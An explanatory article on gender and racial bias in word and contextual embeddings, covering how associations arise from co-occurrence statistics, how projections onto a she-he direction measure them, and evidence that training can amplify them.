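# Social bias in word and contextual embeddings: how it arises, how labelled scales reveal it, and how far it can be removed

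## What word vectors are and what counts as bias in them

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer program. The program derives the list from a large body of text, such as news articles or web pages, so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. Web search, machine translation and the large language models behind chatbots all use some form of embedding.

Word vectors pick up social associations along with the meanings of words. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined an embedding trained on Google News and found that "nurse" and "receptionist" were among the occupations that leaned furthest towards "she". Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, found that in an embedding trained on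 web text, names typical of European Americans lay closer to pleasant words, relative to unpleasant ones, than names typical of African Americans did. Both groups called these associations "bias", but whether the label fits depends on how one defines the word.

### Words as points in a space

Embeddings are based on an observation by linguists in the 1950s that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this "distributional hypothesis" with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word but reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" occur in similar sentences.

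The crudest way to represent a word's surroundings as numbers is to count the words that occur near it. In a set of Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, "pie" occurs near "cherry" 442 times and "computer" twice. Near "digital", "pie" occurs 5 times and "computer" 1,670 times. A word's row of counts is a vector, an ordered list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A full row has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, often between 10,000 and 50,000, and most entries are zero. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe produce much shorter vectors, typically a few hundred numbers long. A single entry in these vectors no longer has a clear meaning, but researchers can still interpret which words lie near each other and in what direction one lies from another.

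Word2vec and GloVe are static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, so "mouse" has the same vector in a text about rodents as in one about computers. Contextual embeddings, which came into wide use with ELMo and BERT in the late 2010s and which large language models also compute, give a word a new vector each time it occurs. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a single static vector could account for less than 5% of the variation among a word's contextual vectors, on average. Two occurrences of the same word were still more similar than occurrences of two different words, though much less so in a model's upper layers.

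In a static embedding, *nurse* has a fixed similarity to *woman*, but in a contextual embedding the similarity depends on which sentences the researcher feeds in, and so does any measure of bias based on it. The definitions below are easiest to follow for static vectors, and they also apply to contextual vectors once the sentences are chosen.

### Dot product, cosine and projection

In an invented space with only two dimensions, the first number measures how much a word has to do with people, and the second runs from male (negative) to female (positive). "Woman" is at (4, 3), "man" at (4, −3) and "nurse" at (12, 5).

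The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries:

nurse · woman = 12 × 4 + 5 × 3 = 63

nurse · man = 12 × 4 + 5 × (−3) = 33

A high dot product means that two vectors have large values in the same dimensions, so it works as a rough score of similarity, but it favours long vectors. Jurafsky and Martin point out that, with raw counts, frequent words have longer vectors because they occur near more words, and more often. If "nurse" were twice as frequent and had the vector (24, 10), its dot product with "woman" would double to 126, even if people used the word in the same way.

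Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which gives 5 for "woman", 5 for "man" and 13 for "nurse":

cos(nurse, woman) = 63 / (13 × 5) ≈ 0.97

cos(nurse, man) = 33 / (13 × 5) ≈ 0.51

The cosine of the angle between two word vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so doubling the vector for "nurse" doesn't change it. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With vectors that count how often each word appears near "pie", "data" and "computer" in Wikipedia, "information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry". Many researchers, including Bolukbasi and colleagues, first scale every vector to length 1, which makes the dot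 product equal to the cosine.

Projection answers a slightly different question, namely how far a vector extends along a chosen direction. Subtracting "man" from "woman" gives (0, 6), a vector of length 6 that points from the male word to the female one. To project "nurse" onto it, take the dot product and divide by the length of the direction:

projection = (12 × 0 + 5 × 6) / 6 = 5

So "nurse" has a projection of 5 units towards the female end, or about 0.38 after scaling its vector to length 1. A negative projection would have put it on the male side. A word at (12, 0) would have a projection of zero and a cosine of 0.8 with both "woman" and "man". In real embeddings, researchers usually build the gender direction from several pairs of words, since any one pair has differences specific to it.

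### Definitional and stereotypical associations

In the invented space, "nurse" is close to "woman", but that alone is not evidence of bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "nurse" is also somewhat close to "man", because nurses, women and men are all human. Almost any word for a kind of person will be fairly near both. The difference between the two distances, here 0.97 against 0.51, suggests bias.

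Even an unequal distance is little evidence of bias by itself. Suppose "mother" is at (3, 4). Its cosine is 0.96 with "woman" and 0 with "man", a wider gap than the one for "nurse", but nobody would want to close it, because a mother is by definition a female parent. This kind of link is called a definitional association. The link between "receptionist" and women is a stereotypical association, because a receptionist is somebody who receives visitors, and the definition leaves gender open. Bolukbasi and colleagues use this distinction to divide the vocabulary into gender-specific words, such as "brother", "queen" and "businesswoman", and gender-neutral words, such as "nurse", "flight attendant" and "shoes". They think a good method for removing bias should weaken stereotypical associations and leave definitional ones alone.

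The cosine similarity between a word and "woman" does not show whether the link is definitional or stereotyped. That depends on what the words mean, so a person has to make the distinction, at least for an initial set of words. The distinction is not always clear. "To nurse" also means to breastfeed, and a static embedding represents the verb and the occupation with one vector, so some of the similarity between "nurse" and "woman" may come from a use in which the link is close to definitional. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write that finding "programmer" closer to "man" than to "woman" suggests a stereotype but is "far from conclusive", since most words have several meanings and comparisons of single pairs are noisy. They therefore compare small sets of words.

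Almost no word is exactly as far from "woman" as from "man", so a gap between the two distances is meaningful only when compared with the usual size of such gaps. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises many studies for leaving out control words, such as random neutral ones, that would provide this comparison.

### Three uses of the word "bias"

Researchers have used "bias" to mean a statistical association, a match with human stereotypes, or a harm to people. Much of the confusion in the field comes from switching between these meanings.

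The broadest sense of bias is statistical. In machine learning, bias often means prior information, which a system needs to act intelligently. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues write that "bias is the regularities discovered". Their first example is that the names of flowers lie closer to pleasant words than the names of insects do. This association wrongs no one, and an embedding with no bias in this sense would be useless because it would contain no regularities and therefore no meanings.

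The second use covers only associations that people themselves hold. Bolukbasi and colleagues define stereotypes as biases that are widely held among a group of people, and they asked crowd workers in the United States to judge the embedding's output. At least half of the ten judges called the analogy "she is to sewing as he is to carpentry" a stereotype. Other researchers have borrowed their measure from a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test, introduced in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998). In this test, a person sorts words as fast as possible with two keys. At first, flower names and pleasant words share one key, while insect names and unpleasant words share the other. Then the flowers and insects are swapped. Researchers use the difference in speed between the two arrangements to measure how strongly the person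 associates the paired ideas.

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (drafted in 2016, published in 2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used cosine similarity instead of reaction time and reproduced every result they tried from the psychological test. They warn against directly comparing their effect sizes with those from the human test, because the "subjects" in their experiments are words, not people. The agreement shows that an embedding contains associations resembling those of human test-takers, but not whether these associations harm anyone.

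The third use concerns harmful bias, which the two versions of the paper describe differently. The draft reserves "prejudice" for harmful biases and holds that people can identify it only by its negative consequences. If so, no algorithm could remove prejudice without help from someone who knows the society in question. The published version calls biases "stereotyped" when they derive from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, and keeps "prejudiced" for actions based on those biases, so a vector itself cannot be prejudiced.

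The three uses differ most visibly when an association is accurate. An embedding that puts "programmer" nearer to "man" reflects a real imbalance in the United States, where 77% of computer programmers were men, according to the University of Bath's *Biased bots human prejudices sneak into AI systems*, an announcement of the work by Caliskan and colleagues. The announcement also gives an example of how this accurate association can mislead. Turkish has a third-person pronoun that does not mark gender, so software translating it into English may choose the gender that the occupation suggests, turning a true generalisation about programmers into an unfounded claim about a particular person. Associations in text can also be inaccurate, because word frequency reflects what people choose to mention. *A Bayesian approach* observes that people write about heads more often than about kidneys, although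 kidneys are no rarer.

Researchers have used the term "bias" loosely. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language software, 54 of them about embeddings. It found "racial bias" applied to the nearness of African American names to unpleasant words, differences in the emotional intensity that software assigns to sentences containing such names, and the tendency of toxicity detectors to rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. Some of these concern how texts portray a group, while the last concerns how software treats people who write in a certain way. Calling a system's behaviour biased is a moral judgement, and Blodgett and colleagues object less to the variety of meanings than to the many papers that never said what was harmful about the behaviour, or to whom.

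### Harms of portrayal and harms of allocation

Blodgett and colleagues based their own classification on a distinction from work by Barocas and others and by Kate Crawford in 2017. An allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly among social groups. A representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) lists several forms of representational harm, including stereotyping, under-representation and the use of derogatory language. It adds that non-binary people may be particularly exposed to allocational harm, because models reproduce the misgendering and erasure that non-binary people face in ordinary life.

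An embedding can contribute to either kind of harm. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe a hypothetical search for a computer science student at a university whose directory holds 127 nearly identical student pages. If the search engine ranks pages using an embedding in which computing terms lie closer to male names, it will rank John's page above Mary's even when the pages differ only in the name. A recruiter is then less likely to find Mary, which is a harm of allocation. When the same embedding completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", that is a harm of portrayal, even if nobody is passed over for a job.

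Blodgett and colleagues argue that harms of portrayal matter in their own right, because language is one way societies keep some groups below others. Many of the papers they read instead treated stereotypes as a warning of worse harms later, usually unfair filtering of résumés. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to do this because other systems take embeddings as input. Of the 146 papers, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique to measure or reduce it.

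## How associations pass from text into the vectors

Word2vec and GloVe learn from running text, without definitions or labels for gender. If "nurse" ends up nearer to "she" than to "he", the cause must be which words occur near each other in the text, or how the training procedure uses that information. For static embeddings, algebra is enough to trace most of the path from text to vectors.

### From a sentence to a table of pairs

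Skip-gram, one of the methods in the word2vec software, slides a window along the text and pairs each word with its neighbours. In "the nurse said she was tired", a window of two words on either side pairs "nurse" with "the", "said" and "she". Each word has a word vector, used when it is in the middle of the window, and a context vector, used when it is a neighbour. Users normally keep only the word vectors after training.

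For each real pair, the program makes *k* fake ones by pairing the same word with randomly drawn contexts. Common words are drawn more often than rare ones. This is the "negative sampling" in the method's full name. The program estimates the probability that a pair is real as 1 / (1 + e^−x), where *x* is the dot product of the word vector and the context vector. It then adjusts the vectors to raise this probability for real pairs and lower it for fake ones.

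Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process ends up. Suppose a corpus yields N pairs, of which n(w) have the word w in the middle, n(c) have c as the context, and n(w, c) have both. Random drawing then produces about k × n(w) × n(c) / N fake copies of the pair. If the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its own best value, the predicted probability should equal the share of real copies among all copies. That happens when e^x equals the number of real copies divided by the number of fake ones, so

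w · c = log [ n(w, c) × N / (n(w) × n(c)) ] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. In terms of probabilities,

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance, given how common each is. It is zero at chance level and positive above it. Skip-gram does not build a table of PMI values, but multiplying its word vectors by its context vectors approximates one, with every entry lowered by log k. Splitting a large table into two smaller ones in this way is called factorisation.

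GloVe starts from an explicit table of how often each pair of words occurs together. It fits the vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors, plus an offset for each word, is close to the logarithm of that count. Errors on frequent pairs get more weight. With GloVe's original settings, a pair counted 100 times or more has full weight, and a pair counted ten times has less than a fifth of that.

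### What the difference between "she" and "he" measures

Take any word and subtract its dot product with the context vector of "he" from its dot product with the context vector of "she". The log k terms cancel, which leaves

PMI(word, she) − PMI(word, he)

= log [ p(word, she) / (p(word) × p(she)) ] − log [ p(word, he) / (p(word) × p(he)) ]

= log [ p(word | she) / p(word | he) ]

The word's overall frequency also cancels, leaving p(word | she), the share of the words near "she" that are this word, divided by the same share for "he". If "nurse" makes up 0.0006 of the words near "she" and 0.0002 of the words near "he", the ratio is 3 and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. The difference would be zero if the shares were equal and about −1.1 if they were swapped.

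Because these are rates, it doesn't matter that many texts mention men more often. Suppose a corpus has one million words near "she" and three million near "he". "Nurse" then occurs 600 times near each pronoun, so the raw counts are equal, but the score is still 1.1.

This result concerns the context vectors of "she" and "he", while the gender direction of the previous section runs between their word vectors. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, bridge the gap by assuming that each word's context vector is its word vector multiplied by a constant λ, the same for all words. In that case

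word · (she − he) = (1/λ) × log [ p(word | she) / p(word | he) ]

with word vectors throughout. Dividing by the length of (she − he) gives the projection, so a word's position on the she-he line is proportional to the logarithm of a ratio that anyone could count in the text. The same holds for GloVe if its offsets equal the logarithms of the words' frequencies, which earlier researchers conjectured to be roughly true in practice.

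Both the constant λ and the perfect fit are idealisations. Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes a table of about 36 billion entries. Vectors with 500 dimensions approximate that table with fewer than 200 million numbers. With five fake pairs per real one, the training objective was 36% away from its best possible value at 500 dimensions and 7% away at 1,000. The formula therefore gives the association to expect from the text, and actual vectors deviate from it.

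### Why raw counts mislead

If vectors only repackage counts, one could measure bias by counting directly in the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues warn against the most obvious method, which is to count phrases such as "male nurse". That phrase is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback", so by these counts nurses would appear more male than quarterbacks.

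Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this kind of gap between the world and its description reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "exhaled" 169,000 times. The same text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. They explain that people try to be informative and interesting, and leave out what a listener will assume anyway, such as that a man has two legs. A writer who expects nurses to be women has no reason to write "female nurse", but may well write "male nurse".

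People's expectations still show in what they write. Gordon and Van Durme point out that presuppositions reveal them. For example, "both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. Pronouns can work in a similar way. A writer who would never write "female nurse" may write that the nurse finished her shift, which adds to the number of times "nurse" and "her" occur together. The choice of seed words therefore matters, because "male" and "female" are more likely than "he" and "she" to appear with exceptions.

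Indirect co-occurrence can also pass associations into the vectors. Words that share many neighbours, as "ongchoi" and "spinach" would, end up close together even if they seldom occur side by side, so "nurse" can move towards "she" through words that occur near both. Bolukbasi and colleagues use this second-order information to explain why "nurse" lies closer to female words in their embedding despite all the male nurses in the text. This effect is possible only because the fit is imperfect. By the derivation above, a perfect fit would leave only direct co-occurrence with the two pronouns in the she-he difference.

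Counting co-occurrences carefully works better than the nurse example suggests. *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and Blasi, 2021) measures gender associations of occupations and first names directly from PMI, with results comparable to those from GloVe and skip-gram. Unlike a distance between vectors, the PMI measure also comes with a confidence interval. It is less reliable for rare words, which may hardly ever occur near any of the seed words.

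### Tracing bias to individual documents

The table of co-occurrence counts for a corpus is the sum of the tables for its individual documents, so in principle each document's contribution to a bias can be measured. Deleting each document in turn, retraining the embedding and measuring the bias again would take too much computation for a million documents. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, estimated the contributions without retraining by using influence functions, which approximate how a fitted model would change if part of its data changed. The calculation is too large for a full GloVe model, so they held everything except the word vectors fixed. Each word vector can then be updated separately, and only the vectors for the few words in the bias test need updating.

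They applied the method to 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and to 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They measured bias with WEAT, which compares how close two groups of words lie to two sets of attribute words. In this case, the groups were science and arts words, and the attributes were male and female words. To check the estimates, they removed sets of articles and retrained. The predicted and actual changes agreed almost perfectly, with a squared correlation of at least 0.985.

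Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in the *Times* corpus, 0.07% of the total, reversed the association between science and men. The top 10,000 articles were chosen by their effect on GloVe, but removing them also cut the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant loss of accuracy on analogy puzzles. Removing 10,000 articles at random made no significant difference.

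Most of the influential articles were on predictable subjects. Those that strengthened the bias included obituaries of male astronomers and a list of 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all men. Those that weakened it included an article on the glass ceiling for women in astronomy, interviews with female scientists and doctors, and several reports on oestrogen research. Some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms of the science or arts words in the test, so their effect must have been indirect. A search based on direct co-occurrence missed much of this influence. In the Wikipedia corpus, removing the ten articles it selected lowered the bias by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten that the influence method found.

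Brunet and colleagues noticed that many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their respective test lists. A rare word's vector is learned from few occurrences, so a handful of articles can move it a long way, and because WEAT averages over short lists, one such word can noticeably change the score. The result is good evidence that particular texts shift particular vectors. It is weaker evidence of how widely a stereotype is spread through a newspaper, and it does not show that the newspaper's stereotypes were confined to 1,000 articles.

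### Whether training adds bias to what the text holds

Researchers can also use the formula for the she-he difference to separate the text's contribution from the training procedure's. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and calculated, for each word, the projection expected from the counts and the actual projection in the trained vectors, which they call the relational inner product association. They averaged both over ten gender pairs, such as woman-man, she-he and Mary-John. They compared 164 words with a definitional link to gender, 68 stereotyped words, and 200 words drawn at random from the rest of the frequent vocabulary. The averages below ignore whether a word leans male or female.

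| Group of words | Expected from the text | Found in the vectors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitional ("queen", "dad") | 0.231 | 0.522 | +0.291 |
| Stereotyped ("nurse", "architect") | 0.253 | 0.450 | +0.197 |
| Other frequent words ("ballpark", "speed") | 0.125 | 0.119 | −0.006 |

The change for the random words was no larger than chance would produce, while the changes for the other two groups were highly significant. Skip-gram therefore amplifies the gender associations that people worry about, and amplifies unobjectionable ones, such as that of "queen", even more. It does not make words in general more gendered than they are in the text, since most of the vocabulary resembles the random group.

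For individual words, the gender association in co-occurrence counts can differ widely from the one in the trained vectors. Negative values on this scale are female. In Wikipedia's counts, "nurse" (−0.190) and "doctor" (−0.135) lean female by similar amounts. In the trained vectors, "nurse" is at −1.047 and "doctor" at −0.059, so counting pairs alone would miss most of the contrast between them. "Architect" moves from slightly female in the counts (−0.063) to male in the vectors (0.162).

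Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to second-order similarity. "King" and "man" share so many contexts that, when the vectors have too few dimensions to fit every entry in the co-occurrence matrix, the two words end up closer than their direct co-occurrence alone would place them. The same mechanism keeps "nurse" associated with women despite mentions of "male nurses" in the text. Whether this counts as correction or amplification depends on whether the vectors are compared with the world or with the text.

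The expected values call for some caution because they rest on estimated constants, including a λ of 1. But an error in those constants would scale all three groups by roughly the same factor, so it could not explain why only two of them grew. The choice of words is a more serious problem. Both gendered lists came from analogies that Bolukbasi and colleagues had generated with another word2vec embedding, so the words were already known to look gendered in such vectors. This selection may account for some of the apparent amplification.

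Training can also introduce associations that have no basis in the text. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that scores based on skip-gram and GloVe tend to make frequent words look male, and that GloVe makes rare words look female on average. This effect remained after the words of the corpus were randomly shuffled, which destroys any real pattern in which words occur together. A measure based directly on PMI did not show the effect, although it leaned slightly male at all frequencies.

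### Masked and next-word prediction

Contextual models learn by filling gaps. During training, BERT predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, and GPT-style models predict each next word from the text before it. In both cases the model computes a vector for the context and scores each candidate word, essentially by a dot product with that word's own vector. It then converts the scores into probabilities. The difference between the scores of "she" and "he" equals

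log [ p(she | context) / p(he | context) ]

If "she" follows a certain phrase three times as often as "he" does, the training loss is lowest when this difference is ln 3, or about 1.1, as before. *A Simple Language Model based on PMI Matrix Approximations* (2017) makes the connection to skip-gram explicit. It replaces skip-gram's single neighbouring word with a vector for all the preceding text, and training then factorises a PMI table of words and preceding passages.

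However, most long passages occur only once, so a model has to generalise from similar ones. Counts alone no longer determine what it will predict, and evidence has to come from experiments on models whose training text is public. The experiments described here measure what models write or answer, not the positions of their internal vectors.

*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compared 22 language models and found that almost all overused "she" when completing sentences about occupations stereotyped as female, while "he" dominated for those stereotyped as male. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared such output with the training text. They sampled up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations from Dolma, the corpus behind the open model OLMo 7B, and counted gendered words in the sentences that mention the occupation. Only 28 occupations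 occurred more often with female words than with male ones. The model's output followed the same pattern more strongly, with an average distance from an even split between the sexes of 0.35, compared with 0.25 in the corpus. Part of that increase may come from the counting method, which discarded any generated text that mentioned both men and women.

Such a correlation does not establish whether the co-occurrences cause the behaviour. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested this by editing the training text, using early checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of two OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters. Each test sentence mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and the model has to identify which person the pronoun refers to. The researchers selected sentences that a checkpoint got right with the stereotypical pronoun and wrong with the other.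 They then returned to an earlier checkpoint, swapped the pronouns in documents that mentioned those occupations, and repeated the training between the two checkpoints.

The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences shrank in both models, more so in the smaller one, for both male-typed and female-typed occupations. Swapping pronouns had this effect even when they did not refer to the person with the occupation, as long as they were in the same document. This is direct evidence that co-occurrence in the text causes part of the bias. Nadkarni and colleagues say that their edits did not capture the sole cause, and the text from earlier in training was still unedited.

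The link to simple counts weakens once developers turn a next-word predictor into an assistant. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3 write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the worker's gender. They tested the base model and the model after each of three further stages of training. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first stage as in the base model, and 3.1 times as high after the last. The occupations still ranked in a familiar order. Relative to an artist, the odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for a secretary and 0.006 times as high for a carpenter.

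The data for the first of these stages, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, do not explain the shift. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones in these data, and the 15 occupations were mostly linked to men. The final assistant version of the older OLMo 7B also wrote about women more often, and Thaler and colleagues suggest that this came from its training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The rejected answers were more male-skewed than the preferred ones, so training the model to avoid them may have pushed it towards women. Overall word counts would not reveal this difference. Nobody has yet tested the explanation by editing the answers and retraining.

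## Placing occupations and other words on a male-female line

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the difference between "she" and "he" in the word2vec embedding trained on Google News. They kept 26,377 lower-case words and phrases from the 50,000 most frequent entries. Because every vector has length 1, all positions fall between −1 and 1. They chose "she" and "he" because both words are frequent and have few other meanings, whereas "man" can also be an exclamation, a verb or a word for people in general.

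### Combining ten word pairs into one direction

To depend less on any single pair, they also combined ten pairs: three of pronouns (she-he, herself-himself and her-his), two of family words (mother-father and daughter-son), one of first names (Mary-John), and four of general words for the sexes (woman-man, girl-boy, female-male and gal-guy). They checked each pair against words suggested by crowd workers, 100 gendered by definition (such as "menswear") and 100 by stereotype (such as "sewing"). A pair classified a word correctly if the word lay closer to the member of the matching gender. She-he classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones correctly. The lowest scores were 75%, for Mary-John on definitional words and for female-male on stereotypical ones.

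If the words in each pair differed only in gender, all ten difference vectors would be parallel. Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why they aren't. First, some pairs have their own associations. For example, "babysit" is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and the gap is wider than for other pairs. Second, some words have extra meanings, as in "to grandfather a regulation". Third, word counts from any finite text contain noise.

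Principal component analysis finds what the differences have in common by choosing the direction g, of length 1, along which their squared projections have the largest sum. In an invented two-dimensional example, the second dimension runs from male (negative) to female (positive), and three pairs have the differences (3, 4), (−3, 4) and (0, 5). The squared projections sum to 9 + 9 + 0 = 18 along the first dimension and 16 + 16 + 25 = 57 along the second. No direction gives a larger sum than 57, so g = (0, 1), which accounts for 57/(18 + 57), or 76%, of the total.

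Principal component analysis usually starts by subtracting the average of all the vectors, which here would remove what the differences have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead subtract each pair's midpoint from its two word vectors, which leaves two opposite vectors, each half the difference between the words. In the Google News embedding, the first component accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, and far more than any other component. For ten random vectors, the shares decline gradually from one component to the next.

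The table below shows the positions of four occupations, with invented vectors, on g and on the lines that two of the three pairs would each define alone. Positive numbers are toward the female end.

| Occupation | Vector, scaled to length 1 | On g | On (3, 4) alone | On (−3, 4) alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | (0.88, 0.47) | 0.47 | 0.91 | −0.15 |
| Nurse | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.38 | 0.86 | −0.25 |
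| Architect | (0.96, −0.28) | −0.28 | 0.35 | −0.80 |
| Engineer | (0.60, −0.80) | −0.80 | −0.28 | −1.00 |

One pair puts the architect on the female side and the other puts the nurse on the male side, although the order of the four occupations is the same. Real pairs can also place the same word on different sides, as happened with "professor" in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020). The paper scored 320 professions with each of ten pairs and measured how consistently the pairs placed each profession on the male or female side. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was only 0.42 to 0.45 for three common bias measures and 0.29 for a fourth.

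Combining the pairs does not guarantee that zero is neutral either. In the Google News embedding, "male" has a positive projection on g, which puts it on the female side, though not as far along as "female". Bolukbasi and colleagues speculate that this is because of phrases such as "male nurse". A small positive or negative position is therefore weak evidence of a word's gender association, and comparing words is safer.

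### Where occupations fall

Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations using only the she-he line and left out words such as "businesswoman", whose spelling indicates gender. The six closest to the female end were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser. The six closest to the male end were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain and architect. "Skipper" and "captain" probably rank there partly because sports reports are common in news.

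Ten crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between these ratings and the projections was 0.51, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This is a moderate correlation, though Bolukbasi and colleagues call it strong, because one ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. The projections partly reflect stereotypes that people recognise, but they also reflect much else.

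Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the same occupations in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages. The occupations' positions had a rank correlation of 0.81 with those in the Google News embedding, which was higher than the correlation between the Google News positions and people's judgments. The order is therefore not peculiar to one corpus or training method. It could still contain errors common to both methods, such as their tendency to make frequent words look male.

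The line is more reliable for groups of words than for single ones. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), which uses projections onto the line to measure stereotypes in search rankings, concludes that projections are a suitable proxy for stereotypical association on average but can be noisy for individual words. One remedy is to report the uncertainty, as *Sexist textbooks* did in a study of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries. It scored each word by its average similarity to female terms minus its average similarity to male ones, and repeated the calculation on 50 random resamplings of the sentences to obtain confidence intervals. "Leader", "authority" and "powerful" leaned furthest towards men, and "wedding", "slim" and "cousins" furthest towards women.

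*The Moral Choice Machine* scores occupations with sentence embeddings, inserting each occupation into question-and-answer templates. On its scale, "receptionist" is at 0.817, "nurse" at 0.724, "plumber" at −0.575 and "president" at −0.576. These numbers are not comparable with projections of word vectors because the scale is built differently.

To summarise a whole embedding in one number, Bolukbasi and colleagues average the positions of words that ought to be neutral, ignoring their signs:

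DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

Here N is the set of neutral words, |N| is the number of words in it, and the sum runs over every word w in the set. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, each word counts in proportion to its distance from zero. With c = 0, any overlap with g, however small, counts as 1, which might suit uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference is unacceptable. The four invented occupations above have a DirectBias of 0.48 with c = 1.

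For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, the value was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but they give no baseline. In 300 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction would give about 0.046 on average, so the occupations score less than twice what chance would produce. A comparison with control words gives stronger evidence. In *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), a workshop paper by the same team, the positions on the he-she line of 88 words that crowd workers had suggested as stereotyped had a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with about 0.07 for randomly chosen background words.

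### Academic subjects

There is less evidence on academic subjects, and most of it doesn't include exact positions. Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, used a GloVe embedding trained on Wikipedia and news to compare words for maths, science and the arts with the "he" and "she" categories of LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. Maths and science words were closer to the male category and arts words were closer to the female one, but the paper shows these positions only in a plot, without numerical values.

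Their list of the most gendered of 62 occupations gives some idea of where related degree subjects might fall on the line. Engineer, surveyor and architect were among the most male, and psychologist, pharmacist, radiographer and designer were among the most female. "Secretary" was also among the most male, probably because news reports often mention secretaries of state, and the word has the same vector whether it refers to them or to office workers.

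A year before the work on Google News, Schmidt (2015), in *Rejecting the gender binary*, drew a she-he line in an embedding trained on about 14 million student reviews of university teachers. He removed the gender component from all the words and then looked for male-leaning and female-leaning words that had become each other's closest partners. The 377 pairs included philosophy and sociology, policing and victimology, and chemists and nurses, with the male-leaning word first. He compared only words whose cosine with the gender direction was at least 0.05 on either the male or the female side. Because this threshold is low, the pairs show which way a word leaned but not how strongly.

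In Schmidt's pairs, "wife" leaned male and "husband" leaned female, presumably because students mention wives when they write about male teachers. The line reflects which words occur together, so a word's position need not match its meaning.

The names a language model generates can show which gender it associates with a subject, though this measures the model's output, not its vectors. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) asked several models for names in different academic disciplines. In Persian, the names for most disciplines skewed heavily male, and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced no female names for engineering and technology or for business and economics. According to figures the study cites, women make up about 70% of engineering and STEM graduates in Iran, so the models' names did not follow the local pattern.

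### Analogies as evidence of stereotypes

Bolukbasi and colleagues also used the gender direction to search for pairs of words that differ in the same way as "she" and "he". Their generator gives a pair of words x and y the score

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y), if the distance between x and y is at most 1

and a score of 0 if the words are further apart. For vectors of length 1, this limit means that the cosine between the two words must be at least 0.5. Without it, "her" would be the best female partner for the vast majority of words, because it is so much more feminine than they are.

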